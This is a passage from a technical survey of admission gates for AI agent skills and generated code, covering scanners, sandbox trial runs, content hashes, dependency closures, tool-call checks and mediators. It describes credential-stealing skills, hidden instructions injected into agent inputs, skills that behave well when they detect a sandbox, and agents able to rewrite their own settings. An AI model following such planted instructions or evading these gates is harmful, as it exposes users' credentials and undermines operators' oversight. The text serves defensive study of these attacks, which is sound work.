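In He and Yu's Validator Loop, people or tools first write the protocol and seal it together with a list of approved validators. A generator may then propose any number of programs, but it cannot change the protocol. A validator checks each program's formats, tests its behavior and monitors it as it runs to see whether it stays within its limits. The gate admits only programs that satisfy all three kinds of invariant.

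Each admission produces an evidence record,

E = H(P, I, V, R, t).

Here I is the program, V identifies the validators and their versions, R contains the results, and t records the time, the environment and how the program was made. H is a cryptographic digest (a short fingerprint that changes if any of these inputs change) or a signed statement about them. The record ties the approval to one program and one protocol, so nobody can pass it off as approval of another. While the program is in use, monitors outside it add signed records of what they observe. These records form the evidence chain, in which each new record incorporates the one before it, so a later change to the history would be detectable.

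He and Yu prove that every admitted program satisfies the protocol if the validator is sound, meaning that it never passes a program that violates the protocol. This condition is hard to meet. The rule about repeated invoices covers every invoice and every state of the ledger, but tests can try only some of them, so a validator that relies on tests can pass an adapter that breaks the rule. The evidence record would still reliably show which tests the adapter passed, but not whether it obeys the rule.

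The proposal applies the uniform principle consistently, but nobody has yet shown that it works in practice. He and Yu suggest experiments to compare it with ordinary specifications and tests, for example on how often it blocks forbidden network access or file writes, but they report no measurements.

### The admission gate in DefenseClaw

DefenseClaw, a security tool from Cisco, has a working gate for agent skills and other extensions. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered it in March 2026 and described its scan before use as admission control. According to Cisco's *Admission gate*, a page of the tool's documentation, a new skill goes through these steps:

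1. A program that watches for new skills finds the folder and waits until its files stop changing.
2. The gate looks for the skill on a block list and an allow list, which people maintain by hand.
3. A scanner examines the skill.
4. A policy turns the scan result into a decision.
5. The gate checks the lists again, in case someone changed them during the scan.

Cisco's *Skill scanner* describes a scanner that reads a skill's instructions, tool definitions and embedded files, and checks signatures on signed manifests. Five analyzers run in parallel, including one that looks for text meant to override the agent's own instructions. The result includes a severity level, and the operator's policy determines what happens next. In the sample policy in Cisco's *Setup skill scanner*, a high or critical finding quarantines the files, disables the skill and blocks installation. A medium finding does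 none of these, and the agent can still use the skill.

DefenseClaw's allow list is an exception to uniform admission. DefenseClaw can skip automatic enforcement for a skill on the list even when the scanner has found a serious problem, though the scan result stays in the audit trail for investigators to see later. The sample policy goes further and lets the organization's own ("first-party") skills bypass the scan if they are on the list. A company could therefore admit its own copy of a skill unscanned and block an identical copy from outside.

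Cisco states in its announcement that "Nothing bypasses the admission gate." This can be true in a narrow sense, because an allowed skill still passes through the gate, but the gate doesn't act on what the scanner finds.

In Cisco's sample command, the operator adds an allow entry for a skill by name and gives the reason "reviewed by eng-security". Such a review can count as evidence under a uniform rule, but a name is a poor way to record it, because identical skills can have different names and a skill can change after the review.

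The policy can also use information about who signed an extension and where it came from, such as an internal registry, according to Cisco's *Scanner policies*. Code that the agent writes goes through a different scanner, CodeGuard, which Cisco says checks for problems such as embedded private keys before the file is saved. The same script could therefore get a different result depending on whether the agent wrote it or it arrived in a skill. A uniform gate would run both scanners on every script.

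Cisco acknowledges that DefenseClaw does not prove that a skill is risk-free. For high-risk uses, Cisco recommends adding human review, sandboxes and low-privilege credentials. DefenseClaw also has an observe mode that records findings without blocking anything, so an installed gate may not be enforcing its decisions.

### What a clean scan is worth

The value of a clean scan depends partly on how many malicious skills are in circulation. The security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the public marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant, and found that 341, about 12 percent, were malicious (*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026). The Hacker News reported the count on February 2, 2026, and noted that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub.

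Of the 341 malicious skills, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign. Their documentation listed a required install that was actually a program for stealing passwords and other data. Without that campaign, the malicious share would have been 6 of 2,522 skills, or about 0.2 percent. By February 16, the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, just under 8 percent. One attacker can therefore change a source's base rate of malicious code within weeks.

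*MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Snyk Agent Scan caught 28.7 percent of the malicious skills and raised 82 false alarms. VirusTotal caught 21.6 percent and raised four. These tools respond to clear technical signs of an attack, but the harmful step in a skill often looks like an ordinary setup requirement. Scanners that use a language model to judge a skill's purpose caught more, but also flagged harmless skills that install helper programs or ask for access tokens.

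By the same odds calculation as for the registry adapters, a clean scan at Snyk's rates would lower the chance that a skill is malicious from 12 percent to about 9 percent. That is hardly enough to justify giving the skill more privileges. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) also found static scanners easy to evade, and proposes trial runs as a better basis for admission.

### How SkillDetonate watches a trial run

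To steal a password, a malicious skill has to read it and send it somewhere, and to install a harmful program, it has to save or run a file. SkillDetonate, the tool presented in *Cloak and Detonate*, lets an AI agent use the skill in a sandbox and looks for such effects. It records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system's kernel to open files, start other programs or connect to a network.

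The operator lists sensitive files, such as those with login keys. If the agent or a program in the skill tries to read one, SkillDetonate returns a unique marker instead of the real contents. To track the data, SkillDetonate also marks any file that a program writes after reading a marked one, even if the program has compressed or encrypted the data. The language model receives only the marker, so if the marker appears in one of its later commands, the data must have come from the sensitive file.

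While running, a skill can also write new instructions for the agent. SkillDetonate gives these to the agent in the same session to observe their effects too.

Two rules determine the verdict, and the agent's own opinion of the skill does not count. Under the confidentiality rule, data from sensitive files may not reach any network address the operator has not approved. Under the integrity rule, the skill may write only to approved folders and may not install or run programs from untrusted sources.

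One skill Koi found was a weather tool that sent the contents of the agent's credentials file to an outside website. In SkillDetonate, the tool would receive a marker instead of the credentials, and sending that marker to the website would break the confidentiality rule. A harmless weather tool that only contacts a forecast service would not break it. The tracking separates the two cases. Without it, the share of harmless skills flagged rose from 2 to 16 percent.

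On a synthetic benchmark, SkillDetonate detected 97 percent of malicious skills, averaged over original and disguised versions, and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of harmless ones. On real malicious skills, it detected 87 percent. It took about two and a half minutes per skill, compared with 21 seconds for the static scanner in the same test. Checking 10,000 skills with SkillDetonate in a single sandbox would take almost 18 days.

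Both test sets were limited. SkillDetonate flagged three of 150 harmless samples, which were three versions each of 50 skills. Even if all 150 were independent, that result would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 6 percent. The researchers started with 703 real malicious skills and kept the 622 whose harm they could reproduce in a Linux sandbox. If the other 81 counted as missed, the detection rate would be about 77 percent.

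Most of the skills that SkillDetonate missed contained a harmful instruction that the agent read but didn't follow. In other cases, the attack needed a server, account or access key that the sandbox lacked, or the run reached the time limit. A malicious skill may also behave well if it detects a sandbox. The researchers suggest varied environments, repeated runs and an agent that follows every instruction, but they do not claim that any of these would reveal all hidden behavior.

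Repeated runs also matter for uniformity, because an agent may follow an instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, so two identical skills could get different verdicts. To treat them alike, a gate has to share results among identical copies and count one confirmed violation against every copy.

Neither of SkillDetonate's rules covers ordinary errors, so an adapter that books every invoice twice in the approved ledger would pass.

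### An example with 10,000 skills

Suppose a company's gate receives 10,000 skills, of which 12 percent are malicious, the share in Koi's first count. The gate runs each skill in a sandbox, catches 87 percent of the malicious ones and refuses 2 percent of the good ones.

| | Malicious | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 1,044 | 176 | 1,220 |
| Admitted | 156 | 8,624 | 8,780 |

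The gate cuts the share of malicious skills from 12 percent to about 1.8 percent among the skills it admits, a much larger improvement than a clean scan gave at Snyk's rates. But it still admits 156 malicious skills.

The 87 percent detection rate comes from real malicious skills, and the 2 percent false-refusal rate comes from harmless skills in the synthetic benchmark. Nobody measured both rates on the same sample of real skills, so the table is an illustration rather than a forecast. If the gate wrongly refused 6 percent of good skills, it would refuse 528 instead of 176. If it caught only 77 percent of malicious skills, it would admit 276 instead of 156.

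The consequences depend on what the admitted skills can access. If all 8,780 inherited the accounting agent's privileges, the 156 malicious ones could read payroll files and make payments. At these error rates, a clean trial run could justify letting a skill format reports in a sandbox without credentials. The company would need more evidence, such as independent tests and a review, before giving a skill access to the ledger, whether the skill came from the marketplace or the company's own agent.

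## Tying a decision to exact content

A review, a test log or a trial run is evidence about the files that somebody examined. If a gate admits the invoice adapter on that evidence and a different version later loads under the same name, the evidence doesn't apply to the new version. The gate therefore has to record exactly which content it approved and compare that record with the content about to run.

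### What hashes, signatures and attestations prove

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 computes a short fingerprint of a file, the kind used in He and Yu's evidence records. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the adapter on a machine has the same hash as the one a colleague reviewed, the gate can treat them as the same file. The hash does not show who wrote the file or whether it is harmful.

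A signer computes a digital signature from a file and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed these exact bytes, but that person may be a thief who copied the key rather than the maintainer.

A provenance attestation is a signed statement about how an artifact was made. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the build system signs a record of the source code and the builder that produced the artifact. Two frameworks for this are in-toto, which verifies the intended steps and materials of a software supply chain, and SLSA, which specifies increasingly strong guarantees about builds and their provenance (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*).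 An attestation can expose a file that someone uploaded in place of the one the build system produced, but not a backdoor in the source code, because the build system would compile the backdoor and sign an accurate record of doing so.

None of the three proves that an artifact behaves well, but an attestation that links a compiled file to its source can let a gate apply a review of the source to the compiled file. This is useful because reviewers usually read source code, while machines often run a compiled version with a different hash.

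### One valid signature, two behaviors

Suppose the maintainers of the registry's invoice adapter sign version 1.3, and a reviewer finds it harmless. An attacker then steals their key, signs version 1.4 and publishes it. The new version also sends a copy of every invoice to an outside server. Let K be the maintainers' public key, a the file that the gate receives, σ its signature and h the hash of the reviewed version. The gate could use either of two rules:

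Verify(K, a, σ) = true

H(a) = h

The first rule accepts every file anyone ever signs with this key, including version 1.4, while the second accepts only version 1.3. The first rule can fail if someone steals the key, or if an honest maintainer signs a version with a serious mistake.

A single signature can cover both a harmless and a harmful adapter. Version 1.3, for example, may load the latest release of a PDF parser from the registry instead of containing its own parsing code. If a new release of the parser changes the bank account numbers it reads from invoices, the adapter becomes harmful, but its signature and hash remain valid because none of its signed files have changed. The gate would have to hash the parser too to detect the change.

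### The fields of a decision record

A record for the invoice adapter needs at least six fields.

| Field | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | Hash of all files in the package, including the manifest | Someone changes a file after approval |
| Dependencies | Exact version and hash of the PDF parser and everything it loads | An update changes the adapter's behavior from outside |
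| Requested capabilities | Read the invoice folder, append to the ledger | A later manifest asks for payments as well |
| Signer | Key of the accountant who reviewed the files | Nobody can tell whose judgment the gate relied on |
| Version | 1.3 | Someone offers an old release with a known flaw |
| Expiry | June 30, 2027 | A mistaken approval lasts indefinitely |

The hash has to cover the manifest. Otherwise someone could attach a manifest with more privileges to code that the gate has already approved.

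The signer field should identify the person or system that vouches for the evidence, who need not be the author. If somebody steals the signer's key, the company can use the field to find and suspend every decision that relied on that key.

A version number is necessary because a hash doesn't show which version is newer. After engineers discover a flaw in version 1.2, its hash is still correct and its signature is still valid. A gate that records the highest version it has accepted can refuse 1.2 once it has accepted a later version. Expiry helps when the file stays the same but people learn more about it. A company can revoke an approval as soon as it learns of a flaw, and the expiry date limits the damage if nobody revokes it.

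The gate can look up this record by content hash instead of by name or download address. Identical copies of the adapter from the engineer, the agent and the registry then lead to the same record, so the lookup doesn't depend on which copy the gate received.

### A signed manifest for skills

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, applies several of these fields to agent skills. The proposal treats a skill as three parts:

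skill = (M, content, σ)

M is the manifest, the content is usually the main instruction file and the scripts it refers to, and σ is a signature over both. The manifest must contain a confidentiality label, the declared capabilities, the signer, a version number that can only increase, and a verification level.

The runtime, the program that loads the skills, checks all this at startup, before it reads any outside input:

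1. It checks the format of the manifest and rejects unknown or missing fields.
2. It looks for the signer in a locked list of trusted keys.
3. It verifies the signature.
4. It checks that the signer may approve skills with this confidentiality label.
5. It checks that the person running the agent may use such skills.
6. It checks that the signer may assign the stated verification level.
7. It registers the declared capabilities with the gate.

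A failure at any step stops the skill from loading.

The verification level records trust in a skill's behavior separately from its signature. Even with a valid signature, a skill starts as "unverified", and while it is unverified, a person or a policy must approve every irreversible action taken with it. At the "declared" level, a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within its declared capabilities, so the runtime automatically approves irreversible actions within those capabilities. A "tested" skill has also passed trials with agents told to behave destructively. The highest level requires a machine-checkable proof, which Metere calls aspirational for now.

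The agent cannot raise a skill's level during a session. If someone approves an edit to a loaded skill, the result is a new skill that must go through verification before the next session. The default is the same for skills from a registry, the operator and the agent itself, which fits a uniform rule well. The "declared" level fits that rule only if the signer has read those exact files, since otherwise the decision relies on the signer's reputation instead of evidence.

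Metere drew the design from enclawed, a working open-source framework, but the published measurements test a different part of the framework, a check that compares the audit log with the changes an agent has made to a set of files. The check raised no false alarms in 5,400 clean runs and flagged all 21,600 runs that contained a deliberate fault, such as a log entry for a change that never happened. It compares only the operation and its target, so it would miss an adapter that writes the wrong amount to the right ledger. Nobody has measured whether the manifest keeps harmful skills out.

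The manifest also has no required fields for expiry or indirect dependencies. A signature over the instructions and scripts does not cover a package that one of the scripts downloads later.

### ClosureBound and indirect dependencies

Zhu and Wang designed ClosureBound to close this gap. In their main example, a user authorizes version 1.3 of a skill called invoice-pay to make one payment to a supplier. The skill uses version 2.1 of a helper called bank-wire but does not require that specific version. When version 2.2 appears, the skill loads it automatically. The new version contacts an analytics service and changes the payment's recipient, but the signature on invoice-pay remains valid.

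A closure is everything a skill depends on, directly or indirectly. ClosureBound starts from the skill and follows its references to instructions, files, other skills, packages, tools, models and services. For each item it finds, it creates a record with the exact version and content hash, and then hashes the record. It does the same for each connection, such as "this skill runs that helper". Leaving aside the treatment of circular dependencies, the result is one hash for the whole closure:

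ρ = H(h(root), sorted item hashes, sorted connection hashes)

Sorting the items means that the order in which ClosureBound finds them makes no difference. The connections matter because two skills can have the same parts but different risks. For example, one may call a package only through a sandboxed helper, while the other calls it directly.

Each permission is valid for a single value of ρ. ClosureBound recomputes ρ just before an action takes effect, and if it has changed, refuses the action or requires a new authorization. It also refuses if it cannot identify a dependency exactly, for example because the skill specifies the "latest" version.

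Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 40 cases they had written themselves, 32 unsafe and eight harmless. They also removed some of the checks to see what would get through.

| What the gate checks | Unsafe cases allowed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Descriptive information and manifest only | 32 |
| Identity of the skill itself | 26 |
| Full closure, when the skill loads | 20 |
| Full ClosureBound, including the action itself | 0 |

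The full version also decided all eight harmless cases correctly. The other cases include expired permissions and wrong payment amounts, so even a full closure check at loading allows 20 of them. Because Zhu and Wang wrote the cases to match the checks, the results show that each check does something the others don't, but not how well ClosureBound would stop real attacks. The code is not public and does not connect to real package managers or services.

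A separate audit of 549 public skills, from one Anthropic and one OpenAI repository, shows how hard it is to find a skill's closure. Of the 526 skills that came with additional files, only 21 named all of them in the main instruction file. The audit also found 67 skills with links to files outside their own folder. None had a field listing its dependencies, and the skill format does not require one. A gate therefore cannot rely on a skill's main file to identify its dependencies. The audit compared names and links without running any skills, so it cannot show which of these files the skills load.

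ClosureBound's guarantees depend on finding every dependency that matters. Remote services are especially difficult, because a provider can replace the software behind an address without changing the address or the interface. ClosureBound can detect this only if the provider supplies reliable evidence of the deployed version. It also does not judge whether a skill is harmless, and a malicious package with a fixed version gives the same hash every time.

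### ZitPit and first-seen artifacts

A gate needs a rule for content that has no decision record yet. *ZitPit* (2026), by Taylor, Brousseau and colleagues, describes an open-source system that holds back external software when it first appears and makes an explicit decision before letting it run.

A request usually names something that can change, such as the current version of a code repository. ZitPit first resolves that name to a fixed identity, such as the hash of one commit (a saved state of the repository). It then records the original request, the fixed identity, the result of any provenance check, the verdict, a pointer to the evidence, the context, and whether the approval has expired or been revoked.

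The verdict can be more specific than yes or no. ZitPit has separate verdicts for blocking, downloading, unpacking, building without network access, testing without secrets, running on a developer's machine and running in an automated build system. The registry's invoice adapter could start with permission to be downloaded and gain further permissions as evidence accumulates.

Taylor and colleagues measured speed because people tend to bypass a gate that slows them down. They timed the request that Git, the standard version-control tool, makes to list the versions in a repository. Across five public repositories, median times were 433 to 1,062 milliseconds over the internet and 32 to 44 milliseconds when ZitPit answered from an approved copy on disk. They took only five samples per repository with each method and did not time downloads or installation.

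The measurements do not show that ZitPit recognizes harmful software, and the developers do not claim that it does. They acknowledge that a trusted publisher can still ship bad code. Control over the package managers npm and PyPI, two of the most common routes for outside code, is only planned.

ZitPit's definition of an artifact covers external code and configuration that comes with a repository, so an adapter the agent writes from scratch on the same machine would not count as first-seen. A uniform gate could use the same procedure for any content hash it does not recognize, including the hashes of local files.

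### How content changes between review and use

Several cases from 2026 show how an approval can cover content that nobody approved. In one, a skill linked to outside content that changed after the review. A security firm says it counted 26,000 agents involved. In another, copies of skills on skills.sh, a public directory, changed after they became popular. In a third, plugins were pinned to a particular version, but the client programs did not check the delivered code against the pin.

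These cases have different causes. The review had not fixed the linked content, so even a hash of all the skill's own files would have matched. One remedy is to save a copy of the linked content during review, include it in the hash and make the agent read only that copy. If the content has to stay current, as a list of exchange rates does, the agent should treat it as external data, not as part of the approved skill.

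Trust earned by one version of the skill carried over to the altered copies because download counts and good reviews are attached to a skill's name, even though the risk depends on its files. A gate that looks up decisions by hash would treat the altered skill as unknown, however popular the earlier version was.

The unchecked pins are the simplest failure. A pin specifies which code should arrive, but it protects nobody unless a program hashes the delivered files and blocks them from loading if they don't match the pin.

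A similar gap can occur on a single machine. Suppose the gate hashes and approves the invoice adapter in the agent's workspace, and the loader opens the file a second later. The agent, or another program with access to the workspace, could replace the file in between. To prevent this, the gate can copy the adapter to a place where the agent cannot write, hash the copy and have the loader run that copy.

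### Approvals and hand-offs in L3M

*L3M* (2026), by Eisenach, George and colleagues at Amazon, describes a system for running agents that stores some approvals as hashes. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program, but only a person can approve it. The hash covers the Makefile, the files it directly includes and the scripts its commands call, and is stored where no agent session can change it. If any of these files change, L3M does not run the build until a person approves the Makefile again. The model also cannot add its own arguments to the approved commands.

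L3M can also divide the work between two agents. The first builds a program but cannot run it. The second receives the finished program by its hash, can run it but not change it, and can write only to a new output folder. If a malicious web page misleads the first agent into building a harmful program, that program does not run unless somebody hands it to the second agent. The build itself needs a sandbox, because building a program can also run code.

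L3M limits the privileges of small tools that an agent writes for itself, without requiring human approval. The agent writes the tool in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The tool must declare the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network, and cannot use any others. L3M loads the tool only if the agent already has those kinds of access. A tool that declares file writing receives the agent's own permission for it, which covers every folder the agent may change, so a tool that needs to write one file can still get more access than it needs.

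Eisenach and colleagues proved several of the checks in Lean, including the rule that the model cannot pass arguments to an approved build. They argue, but have not proved, that the checks together confine a malicious program. In particular, they have no proof that such a program cannot affect the machine while L3M is loading it. They do not claim that an approved program is correct.

### When a decision needs renewing

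An admission decision should lapse when the code, a dependency or the agent's configuration changes in a way that could affect the evidence. Let hₐ, h_d and h_c be the hashes of the code a, the dependencies d and the configuration c at the time of the decision, and let T be its expiry date. The decision still holds at time t if

H(aₜ) = hₐ, H(dₜ) = h_d, H(cₜ) = h_c and t < T,

and nobody has revoked it. If any condition fails, the gate has to decide again.

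Any change to the code, even a corrected spelling mistake, changes the hash, and the hash alone does not show whether the change is harmless. The gate can still reuse evidence that the change does not affect. If an engineer changes only the adapter's help text, a reviewer can read the difference in a minute, and the tests can rerun automatically. ClosureBound's design includes a report that lists the items, connections and permitted effects that have changed, so that a reviewer does not have to start over.

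Dependencies could cause far more renewals. Suppose the invoice adapter relies on 40 packages, directly or indirectly, and each publishes three updates a year. If the adapter always used the latest versions, the gate would have to renew its decision 120 times a year. Fixing the versions and updating them together once a month reduces this to 12, but an urgent security fix might wait for weeks unless the company makes an exception. Zhu and Wang suggest that a permission could cover a range of versions if a trusted policy has approved that range in advance. This saves work, but the company then relies on the policy for versions that nobody has examined.

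The agent's configuration includes the model, its standing instructions, the available tools and the current permissions. These matter most for agent skills. One model may ignore a harmful instruction that another follows, so a trial run with the first is poor evidence for admitting the skill with the second. Trial results can also stop applying when the agent gets new tools. A skill that tells the agent to "share the results" may be harmless until someone gives the agent access to email.

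The invoice adapter is ordinary code and runs the same way whichever model calls it, so its record may need to include only the settings that affect it, such as the ledger's address and the account it uses. Hashing the entire configuration for every artifact would be wasteful. If a company has 200 skills and repeats a two-and-a-half-minute trial run of each after every small edit to the agent's instructions, each edit uses more than eight hours of sandbox time.

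### Configuration attestation

A gate can compare configurations only if it knows which one is in use. Configuration attestation is a signed statement of the settings under which an agent is running. It could work as follows for the accounting agent:

1. The gate sends a random number to the agent's harness.
2. A trusted part of the harness collects the model's identifier, the standing instructions, the list of tools and the permission settings, and hashes them.
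3. It signs the hash together with the random number, using a key that the agent cannot reach.
4. The gate verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one in the decision record.

The random number prevents someone from presenting an old statement after the settings have changed. The key has to be out of the agent's reach because several coding agents can rewrite their own settings files. If such an agent could also sign statements, it could vouch for its own changes.

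Hosted models limit what the statement can prove. Shan notes that providers can update or retire them, so a harness may correctly report the same model name before and after a change. ClosureBound accepts either the hash of a fixed model file or the provider's identifier for the deployed model, and the company's policy determines which is strong enough for a given task. A company that runs a model on its own machines can hash the model file.

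A record of an agent's configuration is useful even without a signature. L3M stores an agent's standing instructions as the first entry in its log, so investigators can later see what the agent was told. An agent can edit its own copy of some of these instructions, and the new text takes effect when the agent next starts. Investigators could find the edit in the log afterwards, but a gate that compared hashes could require a new decision before the agent continued.

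### Do coding assistants check?

These records are useless if no program reads them. Shan tested whether AI coding assistants look at provenance information before they install software. Shan preregistered the study, depositing the hypotheses and analysis plan before the first trial.

In each trial, an assistant had to install a copy of one of six open-source research projects. Most copies contained added provenance information: a signed release, a build attestation, a list of the software's components or a statement of the project's official channels. Some contained all four, and others had a signature or attestation from the wrong signer. Shan used three models and two harnesses, one of which required approval before each command. The results came from logs of the files opened and the commands run, not from the assistants' accounts.

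Assistants opened any of this information before deciding whether to install in only 9 of 1,920 trials (about 0.5 percent). They then ran an installation command in six of those trials and none in the other three. No assistant in any trial ran a command to verify a signature or an attestation. Without verification, an assistant cannot notice a wrong signer, so forged material would go undetected and the genuine material was of no use.

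More information did not help. In the 192 trials with all four kinds, no assistant opened one before the decision. The approval step made no clear difference either. An assistant opened one before the decision in three of 960 trials in the harness that asked for approval, and in six of 960 in the other. However, a script granted every request, so the study could not measure what a careful person would have done.

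All nine trials involved Claude Sonnet 5, which was used in 360 of the total. A small model running locally was used in 1,200 and usually finished in two steps, which is hardly enough to explore a project. Without that model, the rate would be 9 in 720, or 1.25 percent. Shan also ran 194 trials with three other models, including more expensive ones. In one of these, the assistant opened provenance information before installing, but again no assistant verified it.

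The study covered only six projects, with one fixed prompt for each harness. The assistants had no network connection, so most installation commands failed because other packages were missing. Their behavior could differ in everyday use, or with a prompt that includes an instruction to verify installations. But even an assistant that verified 99 installations out of 100 would leave one unverified, and an attacker who can insert text into its input could try to persuade it that the check was unnecessary.

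Shan concludes that the check has to be part of the harness. The agent can ask to install the invoice adapter, but ordinary code should hash the delivered files, find the decision record and refuse to load anything that does not match. This code has to cover every way a file can start running, including shell commands, and the agent must not be able to change the code or the records it uses. Shan did not test such a harness, so its effect on security and everyday work remains unmeasured.

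Such a harness could not rely on publishers to supply the evidence. In an earlier set of 30 research projects that Shan checked by hand, two published signed releases, one had an attestation and none listed its components. A gate can compute a content hash itself, so it can tie its decision to exact bytes even when an artifact is unsigned.

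## What only a check at the moment of action can settle

A matching hash guarantees that an agent skill's files are the ones somebody approved, but what a model does after reading them also depends on the user's request and everything else in its input. Some harm therefore becomes visible only when the agent proposes a particular action.

### Two mail skills with the same code

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two skills for sending email. They share an interface and a program that sends whatever text the model gives it. Only their written instructions differ. The harmless skill tells the model to fill in a fixed template, while the malicious one tells it to copy a credential, such as a password, from its input into the message.

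Analyzing the program gives the same result for both skills, and no one can tell from their hashes which one is harmful. A person reading the instructions could notice the difference, unless the attacker phrased the request to look like an ordinary setup step.

When, then, does evidence gathered before execution justify removing the check on outgoing messages? Let M(s) be the probability distribution of the messages a skill sends when the model's input contains the secret s. Li and colleagues' criterion for removing the check is that, in every context and for every pair of secrets s₀ and s₁,

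d(M(s₀), M(s₁)) ≤ δ.

The distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of messages, and δ is a small tolerance. With the fixed template, the credential does not affect the message, so d is 0. If the model always copies the credential, two different credentials always produce different messages, so d is 1.

The formal result assumes that the gate's evidence leads to the same judgment about a safe skill and a leaking one, and that the attacker can produce a context in which the leaking skill violates the criterion. A gate that relies only on this judgment must decide the same way about both skills. If it removed the check for both, the leaking skill would violate the criterion in the attacker's context, so a gate that never allows such a violation must keep the check for both.

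The result applies only where the evidence does not distinguish the two skills, so it does not show that admission is useless. If the program filled in the template and accepted no text from the model, analyzing the code could be enough. The result matters most for skills that let the model decide the content of an action, as many do.

### How PACE checks a tool call

PACE, the system in the paper, checks every tool call just before it runs. At that point, PACE has the exact arguments, the user's request and a record of what the agent has read, and it can still stop the call.

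In one check, PACE records where each value came from and looks for a path from secret or untrusted material to an unsafe effect. The other check lists the call's effects and compares them with permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request, so text the model generates cannot add a permission. For example, if an accountant asks the agent to book July's invoices, a proposal to email the supplier list fails this second check.

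Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. It had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for the lowest, in 76 of 79 combinations of attack type and model. On AgentDojo, which hides instructions in the data that agents read, the most successful type of attack against the GPT model worked 100 percent of the time without a defense and about 8 percent of the time with PACE. PACE helped less on one version of InjecAgent, another benchmark, where the attack success rate against the same model fell from 50.5 to 30.8 percent. Across the full benchmarks, the agents' scores for useful work fell by at most 2.92 percentage points.

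A further experiment on 1,167 cases, with one model, separated the two checks. These are the results on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, another benchmark:

| Checks in use | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Data paths only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
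| Effects only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full system | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

Following data paths prevented attacks mainly because it blocked most of the work. The effect check gave nearly the same protection while blocking much less work. The full system still halved the number of AgentDyn tasks completed in this sample, which has a different mix of tasks from the full benchmark.

The paper's proofs cover a stricter version of PACE than the one in the experiments. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it, and it can repair some calls without rechecking them. None of 30 attacks adapted to the defense succeeded, compared with 21 of 30 without PACE. With so few cases, the true success rate could still be as high as 11 percent.

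### Code that can only propose

*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) applies a similar idea to programs that a model writes. Its example is a device driver, which turns the operating system's requests into commands for hardware such as a disk. A model writes a driver for each machine and replaces it whenever the requirements change. The model may be hostile, and nobody can undo a bad command.

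A proof about the driver would help only if each new version had its own proof, the proof's model of the hardware were complete, and the compiler were trustworthy. Hu and colleagues therefore give the generated driver no access to the device. The driver can only propose commands to a fixed, handwritten mediator, and only the mediator can carry them out.

In their main example, the driver tries to write to the wrong part of a disk:

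1. The operating system asks for a write of eight blocks, 100 to 107, from a memory area called B. The mediator keeps this request and passes it to the driver.
2. The driver asks which slots in the disk's command queue are free. The mediator answers and adds a token, which the driver cannot forge and which is valid only for this request and this state of the queue.
3. The driver proposes to write eight blocks from B, starting at block 200, and chooses a free slot.
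4. The mediator checks the token and compares the proposal with the request it kept. The starting block should be 100, so the mediator refuses, and the disk receives nothing.

The mediator's rule for a write is

operation = WRITE, start = request.start, length = request.length, source = request.source, and slot ∈ free slots.

The driver can choose only the slot. Other defenses could miss the error because every part of the command is permitted. Block 200 is a valid address, and the driver is allowed to read from B. Tests before admission might never have used this address.

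An accounting system could work the same way. Suppose the invoice adapter proposes a ledger entry of $5,000 for a $500 invoice. The adapter has permission to append entries, so a permission check would allow this one. A mediator that has the correct amount from an independent source, such as the purchase order, would refuse it. If the adapter is the only component that can read the amount from a scanned invoice, the mediator has nothing to compare the proposed entry with.

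### Six conditions for such a mediator

Whether a mediator can make this comparison depends on what it can see and control. Hu and colleagues give six conditions:

| Condition | What the mediator needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Each effect shows which operation it belongs to | A raw disk write to a folder's data could be part of creating, deleting or renaming a folder |
| Observable inputs | The mediator sees everything the rule depends on | The right to create a folder depends on the user's identity, which the disk layer doesn't receive |
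| Correlatability | The mediator can group effects into operations and put them in order | Several programs' unlabeled writes arrive mixed together |
| Completeness | Every outside change passes through the mediator | The code changes shared memory directly |
| Enumerable outcomes | The possible results of each operation are known in advance | A device returns a result that the specification doesn't list |
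| Explicit durability | Making data survive a crash is an operation of its own | The disk accepts a write but loses it in a power failure |

The first three depend on the interface where the check takes place, and engineers can arrange the other three at any interface. The mediator should work at the same level as the specification. For the ledger, it should check operations such as "append an entry for invoice 4711" rather than the bytes that the database writes to disk. If it checked the bytes, it would have to reconstruct each operation from them, and so reimplement much of the database it is supposed to check.

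Even a mediator that meets all six conditions cannot make the driver useful. A hostile driver can propose nothing, or always choose the worst permitted option. The mediator also enforces any mistake in its specification. The work is a position paper with no implementation, formal proof or measurements, so it is still unknown whether such a mediator would be small and fast enough for real drivers.

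### When to check and what to check

Hu and colleagues arrange the possible defenses by when the check happens and what it establishes:

| | Is the effect permitted? | Is it the effect the specification calls for? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the code runs | Allow lists, the eBPF verifier | Proof-carrying code, tests against a specification |
| When the code acts | Sandboxes, system-call filters, device-safety monitors | The proposed mediator |

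Engineers must repeat the top-row checks for every new version of the code, while the bottom-row checks stay in place. The write to block 200 is permitted but wrong, so only the checks in the right-hand column could catch it. Those checks also take more preparation, because somebody has to specify the correct effect in enough detail for a machine to check against it.

### New tools without new authority

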